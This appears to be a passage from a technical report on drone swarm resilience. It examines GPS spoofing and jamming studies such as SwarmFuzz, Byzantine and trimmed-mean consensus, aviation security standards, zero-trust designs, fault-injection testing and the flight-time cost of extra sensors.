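Satellite signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive far weaker than any of these, so they are usually the easiest to lose. GPS jamming brought down 46 drones at a show in Hong Kong in 2018, according to a news report cited in *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023). The RNT Foundation campaigns for more robust navigation. Its *Breaking the Formation* (2024) reports that analysts almost universally agree a war between great powers would make satellite navigation unavailable, regionally or worldwide. It treats how swarms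 would then avoid collisions as an open question.

*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, proposes a backup link that uses light, among other ideas for swarms, but gives no test results. Smoke, terrain or another drone could block the light. The radio-free flights by Choi and colleagues are stronger evidence that a swarm can cope with jamming.

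### When satellite positions shift

Suppose eight drones are holding their places in an east–west line, 20 metres apart. False satellite signals shift one drone's calculated position 15 metres east, so its software flies it 15 metres west to correct the apparent error. The drone then reports that it is in its assigned place, although it is actually 15 metres west of it.

| Drones affected | Gaps in the reports | True gaps |
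|---|---|---|
| All eight | 20 m | 20 m, but the whole line is 15 m too far west |
| One in the middle | 20 m | 5 m on its west side and 35 m on its east side |
| The four at the east end | 20 m | 5 m between the two groups, 20 m elsewhere |

When every position has the same error *s*, the error cancels in the difference between any two drones:

*(p₁ + s) − (p₂ + s) = p₁ − p₂*

A position error shared by the whole swarm doesn't change the spacing between drones, but it does in effect move the stored geofence boundary. With the 60-metre margin between inner and outer fences from the earlier example, a 70-metre shift could put a drone 10 metres outside the outer fence while its software placed it at the inner one. The error also shifts stored landing points and the swarm's position relative to anything that doesn't share the error, such as a mast or a passing helicopter.

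When false satellite signals shift only one drone's position estimate, the gap between it and a neighbour can shrink by the full error. Buffered Voronoi cells with a 2.5-metre buffer normally guarantee 5 metres between drone centres. If the drones calculate their cells from broadcast positions, a 5-metre error in one position can eliminate that separation. False satellite signals don't affect the cells if each drone instead measures its neighbours' positions with its own sensors.

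A perfectly equal shift is also less likely than an unequal one. In *Breaking the Formation*, Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas consider it reasonable to assume that spoofing would reach only some members of a swarm, because a swarm can cover a wide area. They also consider the case where several affected drones report the same location, which should at least be easy to detect, since two drones can't occupy one spot.

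Ranganathan and colleagues simulated a swarm that uses Voronoi cells to spread out evenly over an area. They varied the starting layout, the affected drone and the false location, and ran each layout 75 times. False positions lasting only one to three rounds of the calculation could nearly triple the time the swarm took to settle, and the drones flew up to five times as far in total. Small offsets at most doubled the distance. In some layouts the swarm settled faster than usual, though not necessarily in a useful formation. They didn't measure collisions, but the extra flying matters after link loss, when a drone may need its reserve to wait for a landing slot.

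### SwarmFuzz and its 2026 successor

SwarmFuzz, a 2023 tool by Yao and colleagues, searches simulated missions for cases where a false position on one drone makes a different drone crash. Each simulated swarm has 5, 10 or 15 drones, which fly past an obstacle to a destination. The tool first runs the mission without interference and estimates which drones most influence the others. It then shifts one drone's satellite position reading by 5 or 10 metres and looks for a case where another drone hits the obstacle.

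It found such a case in 48.8 per cent of missions on average. With five drones and a 10-metre shift, it succeeded in 49 per cent of missions, about six times the 8 per cent for a search that picked drones and timings at random. This gap is a good measure of the difference between an attack and an accident.

The 2023 study used one control algorithm, Vicsek, and counted only collisions with the obstacle. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) added a better search method and a second algorithm, Olfati-Saber, and ran 100 missions for each setting. The table gives the share of missions in which each search found a way to cause a collision.

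| Algorithm and search | Shift | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 2023 search | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, 2023 search | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, 2026 search | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 2026 search | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 2026 search | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 2026 search | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The most useful result for an authority, which is not in the table, is that the 2023 search found no weaknesses in the Olfati-Saber algorithm but the next version of the tool did. A developer could have presented the 2023 result as evidence of safety.

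The two algorithms fail for different reasons. Vicsek gives more weight to keeping the formation than to avoiding obstacles, so a drone can follow its misplaced neighbour into the obstacle. Olfati-Saber gives avoidance priority, but the drones still hit each other. In one case, the obstacle and neighbouring drones boxed in a drone, which stopped and was hit by another.

These percentages come from simulations with no wind, a constant shift, one fixed obstacle and an attacker who knew the route and the algorithm, so they are not collision rates for real swarms. Both algorithms also steer by adding up competing pulls and pushes, with no separate filter that can override the result. A barrier function used as that filter should prevent some of the failures, provided it doesn't take its positions from the same broadcasts.

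The defensive lessons seem more general. Many existing defences for single drones ignore position shifts of up to 10 metres because they resemble normal satellite error. An error of that size rarely matters to a drone flying alone, but it is half the spacing in the line of eight. Detection must also be fast, because the false position needed to last only 1.15 seconds on average in the Olfati-Saber missions and 8 seconds in the Vicsek ones. Larger groups were more vulnerable, so spacing that is adequate for five drones may not be for fifteen. The drone with the false position may not be one of those that collide, so accident investigators would need the recorders from the whole swarm.

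There is little other evidence on whole swarms. In *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms*, Abima, Bashir and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on single drones and haven't studied cooperating groups enough.

### Agreement among ten members

A compromised member is one that an attacker controls, or whose software has failed in a way that produces false messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic analysis of how many such members a group can contain if the rest must still all make the same decision.

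Three drones can't reliably agree on an order if one of them sends false data. Suppose drone A orders drones B and C to land now, but C reports to B that A's order was to hold. B can't tell whether C's report is false or A sent C a different order.

The problem can be solved with four members if only one lies. A sends its order to B, C and D, who then tell one another what they received. If C lies, B still has matching accounts from A and D. If A lies and gives each of them a different order, B, C and D still end up with the same set of accounts, so they can reach the same decision by applying the same rule. Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. They also proved that agreeing approximately, for example on a start time to within a few minutes, is just as hard as agreeing exactly.

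A group of ten can therefore tolerate three members that send false data, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. In that case, the original method takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages to agree on a single value. Later methods need far fewer, but the number still rises quickly with the size of the group.

If every member signs its messages and nobody can forge a signature, one member can't invent an order from another. The honest members can then agree however many liars there are. In a group of ten with eight liars, the other two would still reach the same decision as each other. Signatures also keep outsiders from posing as members.

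A signature doesn't guarantee that a message is true. A captured drone still has its keys and can sign a false position. A drone that hasn't been captured can also sign one if it receives false satellite signals, because it signs the position its receiver calculates. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution only makes everyone use the same input, and that an important input needs several separate sensors. Yao and colleagues make the same objection to using agreement methods against spoofing. Every member has already received the same false position, so the swarm agrees on it and still collides.

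The proofs also assume that every message between honest members arrives. The unsigned method cannot distinguish a broken link from a faulty member. If the radio loses 40 per cent of messages, each drone in a group of ten would miss messages from an average of 3.6 of its nine neighbours in a round, more than the three faults the group can tolerate.

### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a cheaper method that gets members to converge on a common value over many rounds. In each round, a member does this:

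1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest below its own, where *F* is the number of liars it must tolerate.
3. It averages the rest with its own value.

For example, ten drones must agree on when to start their landing sequence. Seven uncompromised drones propose 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 and 66 seconds from now, and three compromised ones propose 300. A plain average would give 134 seconds. With *F* set to 3, the drone that proposed 62 discards the three 300s and the two values below its own, then averages the rest to get 64. The uncompromised drones always stay within the range of their original proposals, 60 to 66 seconds, but the compromised drones can still influence where in that range the group ends up.

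If all ten members can receive one another's messages, and each member sending false data sends the same data to everyone, the method tolerates four such members. One advantage of broadcast radio is that it makes sending different data to different neighbours harder. If those members can still do so, the limit is at most three, as Lamport and colleagues proved.

| Method, with ten members | Liars tolerated | What remains unsolved |
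|---|---|---|
| Unsigned messages, exact agreement | 3 | Many messages, and lost ones count as faults |
| Signed messages, exact agreement | 8 | Everyone may agree on a false value |
| Discarding extremes, same message to all | 4 | Agreement takes many rounds |
| Discarding extremes, different messages to different members | 3 at most | As above |

Lost messages also weaken this method. One of LeBlanc and colleagues' results shows that the guaranteed tolerance falls by one for each additional neighbour that every member fails to hear, so with four missing neighbours there is no guarantee against even one liar. But the network doesn't have to be well connected all the time. In a simulation with 14 members and one liar, about half the links disappeared in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest members still converged, but more slowly. This is reassuring when the swarm is agreeing on a landing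 time ten minutes away, but not much use for avoiding a collision five seconds away.

An authority can trust this method more than most because Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified the method's main theorem. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) describes the Coq proof, which also filled in details missing from the published proof. Those gaps are a good reason to want computer-checked proofs for the rest of a swarm's software.

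All of this applies to values that the members have in common, such as a start time or a wind estimate, but not to each drone's own position. Ten drones have ten different positions, so there is nothing to average, and the other nine can challenge a drone's false report only if they have measured where it is.

### What the 2025 and 2026 studies add

Voting works best when the voters decide independently. *Local Conformity-Based Evolutionary Game Modeling of UAV Swarm Under Byzantine Attack* (Ren, Zhao and Fang, 2026) models drones that tend to copy their neighbours, and shows how copying spreads false information. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) simulates 300 to 500 drones, each linked to ten others. Under a strong attack, the false consensus misled about 60 per cent of the honest drones, and a conventional method of combining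 reports, which assumes independent errors, became almost useless. The paper's proposed defence stayed nearly perfect in the same simulation.

The simulated drones were combining observations, and the simulation doesn't cover collision avoidance. The result still suggests that a swarm should count separate measurements and ignore how many members repeat them.

A radio signal can itself provide evidence about who sent it. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) treat this evidence as uncertain and let each robot adjust how much it relies on it. They prove that the team can coordinate despite any number of malicious robots, under assumptions they call mild. The designer has to trade quality of coordination against speed, and a swarm low on battery may not be able to take the slower option.

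Protecting a swarm against members that send false data can also conflict with keeping its members apart. Each member needs enough neighbours sending correct data within radio range to outvote those sending false data, so the group has to stay close together even though collision avoidance pushes it apart. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, combine both requirements in one controller based on control barrier functions, which each robot can run using only local information. They have so far tested it only in simulation.

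Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the resilience of UAV networks against GPS spoofing attacks*, propose that drones detect spoofing together. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that most such schemes assume every drone will contribute, although some may save energy by relying on the rest. Drones in the same force have no reason to withhold effort, but a drone with a broken camera or a nearly flat battery has the same effect on the group.

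### Aviation security standards and zero trust

Civil aviation has a standard process for dealing with deliberate interference, published in 2014 by RTCA in the United States as DO-326A and by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-202A. The developer defines what the aircraft's security has to protect and where outsiders could reach it. Engineers then identify threats and grade each by its effect on safety and by how hard it would be to carry out. They add protections and test whether they work. A companion document, published as DO-356A and ED-203A, describes methods for carrying out the process, including tests in which engineers try to defeat the protections.

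This process would suit a swarm in some respects, because it starts from what an attacker could do instead of from failure rates. However, its definition of interference includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, so it doesn't fill STANAG 4671's gap on jamming.

Security evidence can become invalid even if nobody changes the aircraft, unlike safety evidence such as a measured braking distance. A finding that an attack is too difficult can become false overnight, so the authority needs a way to withdraw a clearance quickly.

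The standards were written for individual aircraft, so they leave open where a swarm's security boundary should lie. If the boundary surrounds the whole swarm, a captured drone is inside it and the others trust what it sends. Zero-trust security puts a boundary around each drone instead. TII's proposal allows for threats from inside the swarm as well as outside. Drones authenticate every contact and discount information from a member that appears faulty or under attack.

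A follow-up, TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, adds monitors at three levels. Each drone checks itself, a more capable drone watches its group, and the ground station makes the final decision. It sorts problems into four grades of severity. Jamming of satellite navigation for part of the swarm is in the second-highest grade, and a cyberattack on the whole control system is in the highest.

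A swarm without a control link is most vulnerable to problems of the highest grade, because these go straight to the ground station, which it can't reach. A military version would need a pre-set onboard response for every problem that now ends up at the ground station. TII also suggests letting one drone take control of another that behaves erratically, but an attacker who captured the controlling drone could use it to gain access to the rest.

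The other members still have to avoid a member they distrust, with less reliable information about where it is. It is probably safest to ignore its messages about shared plans, track it with sensors, and give it as much room as an uncooperative aircraft. TII's two papers describe a reasonable design, but neither includes test results.

### Induced faults and fault injection

An attacker can also interfere directly with a drone's sensors or electronics. Yao and colleagues cite research on single drones in which outside interference affected gyroscopes, accelerometers and the optical sensors that measure movement over the ground. The affected drone may drift, tumble or miscalculate its speed, while its neighbours' software predicts its movements as if it were working normally.

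TII recommends a second flight controller that constantly checks the first and takes over if it fails. This helps when one controller has a fault, but if both use the same model of gyroscope, interference that disrupts one may well disrupt the other. The backup should therefore use a different kind of sensor, or at least a different make.

Developers can produce evidence about all of these attacks through fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose and recording whether the swarm stays safe. DO-178C already calls for tests with abnormal inputs, but those tests concern one program, and a swarm's problems often arise between aircraft. A programme for an eight-drone swarm might go like this:

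1. Engineers list the faults, using the hazard analysis, accident reports and published attacks. They include partial faults, such as a receiver that fails while the transmitter keeps working.
2. They inject every fault in simulation, on each drone and in each phase of flight. An automated search, like the one in SwarmFlawFinder, looks for combinations that they missed.
3. They repeat the worst cases on a bench with the real flight computers. They feed false positions to the computers by cable, which avoids broadcasting false satellite signals that other aircraft could receive.
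4. They fly a few cases over an empty range, with software creating the error on board and a safety pilot able to cancel it.

Testing twelve kinds of fault on each of eight drones, in five phases of flight and with three durations, takes 1,440 tests. Testing two faults at once takes 68,400. A computing cluster running ten tests a second would finish those 68,400 in about two hours, but a bench running in real time, at five minutes a test, would need about eight months.

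For each test, the developer should report how long detection took, how close any two drones came and whether the recovery worked. The time available for detection depends on the fault. If a false position drifts at 0.5 metres per second, two drones 20 metres apart take 30 seconds to reach a 5-metre minimum separation. If the recovery needs 5 seconds, the monitor has 25 seconds to detect the drift. If the false position suddenly shifts by 15 metres, detection and recovery must both happen in the few seconds the drone takes to fly that far.

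Developers also need to count false alarms. If every suspicious reading makes the swarm land, an enemy can ground it just by triggering the monitor.

The usual summary of the results is coverage:

*coverage = faults from which the swarm recovered safely / faults injected*

Coverage of 99 per cent in 1,440 tests means 14 failures. That might be acceptable if the faults occurred at random, but an attacker who learned which faults caused the failures would induce only those. An authority should therefore ask for the list of failures and the list of untested faults before the percentage.

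### Independent sensing and its cost

Most of these defences work only if a drone can check the data it receives against its own measurements. Small radios that measure the distance to a neighbour are the cheapest option. In the line of eight drones, the reports would give a gap of 20 metres but the radio would measure 5, and that difference is enough to start a recovery.

Measuring only the distance between drones can miss position errors. If two drones are 100 metres apart and one shifts 10 metres sideways, the distance between them changes by only half a metre. A drone needs neighbours in several directions to detect a sideways shift, and drones flying in a line don't have them. Ranging radios can't detect a shift that affects every drone equally, and a jammer can block them. A measurement that relies on a neighbour's reply is also less trustworthy if that neighbour is compromised.

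A camera that tracks the ground can reveal a shift shared by the whole swarm, but it is of little use in darkness or over water, and its own estimate drifts as the drone flies. A laser scanner measures neighbours without help from them, but the ones Choi and colleagues flew had a short range.

*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* warns that combining sensors on a single drone often fails against false signals that adapt and gradually shift the drone's estimated position. A cross-check can still limit the position error. If a monitor reliably detects any mismatch above 4 metres, designers can add 4 metres to the spacing. Without such a check, they can't be certain that any spacing is enough.

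Extra equipment shortens the flight. The power that a multicopter needs to hover rises with its mass *m*:

*hover power ∝ m^1.5*

The table applies this to a 2-kilogram drone that uses 250 watts and can hover for 30 minutes. The masses and power figures are rough values for small equipment and include any extra computer.

| Added equipment | Mass | Power | Hover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 g | 0 W | 30 min |
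| Ranging radio | 10 g | 1 W | just under 30 min |
| Camera | 100 g | 10 W | 27 min |
| Camera and ranging radio | 110 g | 11 W | just under 27 min |
| Laser scanner | 300 g | 17 W | 23 min |

A camera and a ranging radio seem worth carrying on a drone of this size. They detect different errors, and together they shorten flight time by about a tenth. The shorter flight time still affects safety, because it reduces the reserve for the landing queue.

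On a 700-gram quadcopter, a 300-gram scanner would raise hover power by about 70 per cent and cut flight time by two-fifths, not counting the electricity the scanner itself uses. For drones that small, a ranging radio, wider spacing and fewer aircraft are probably better than a scanner.
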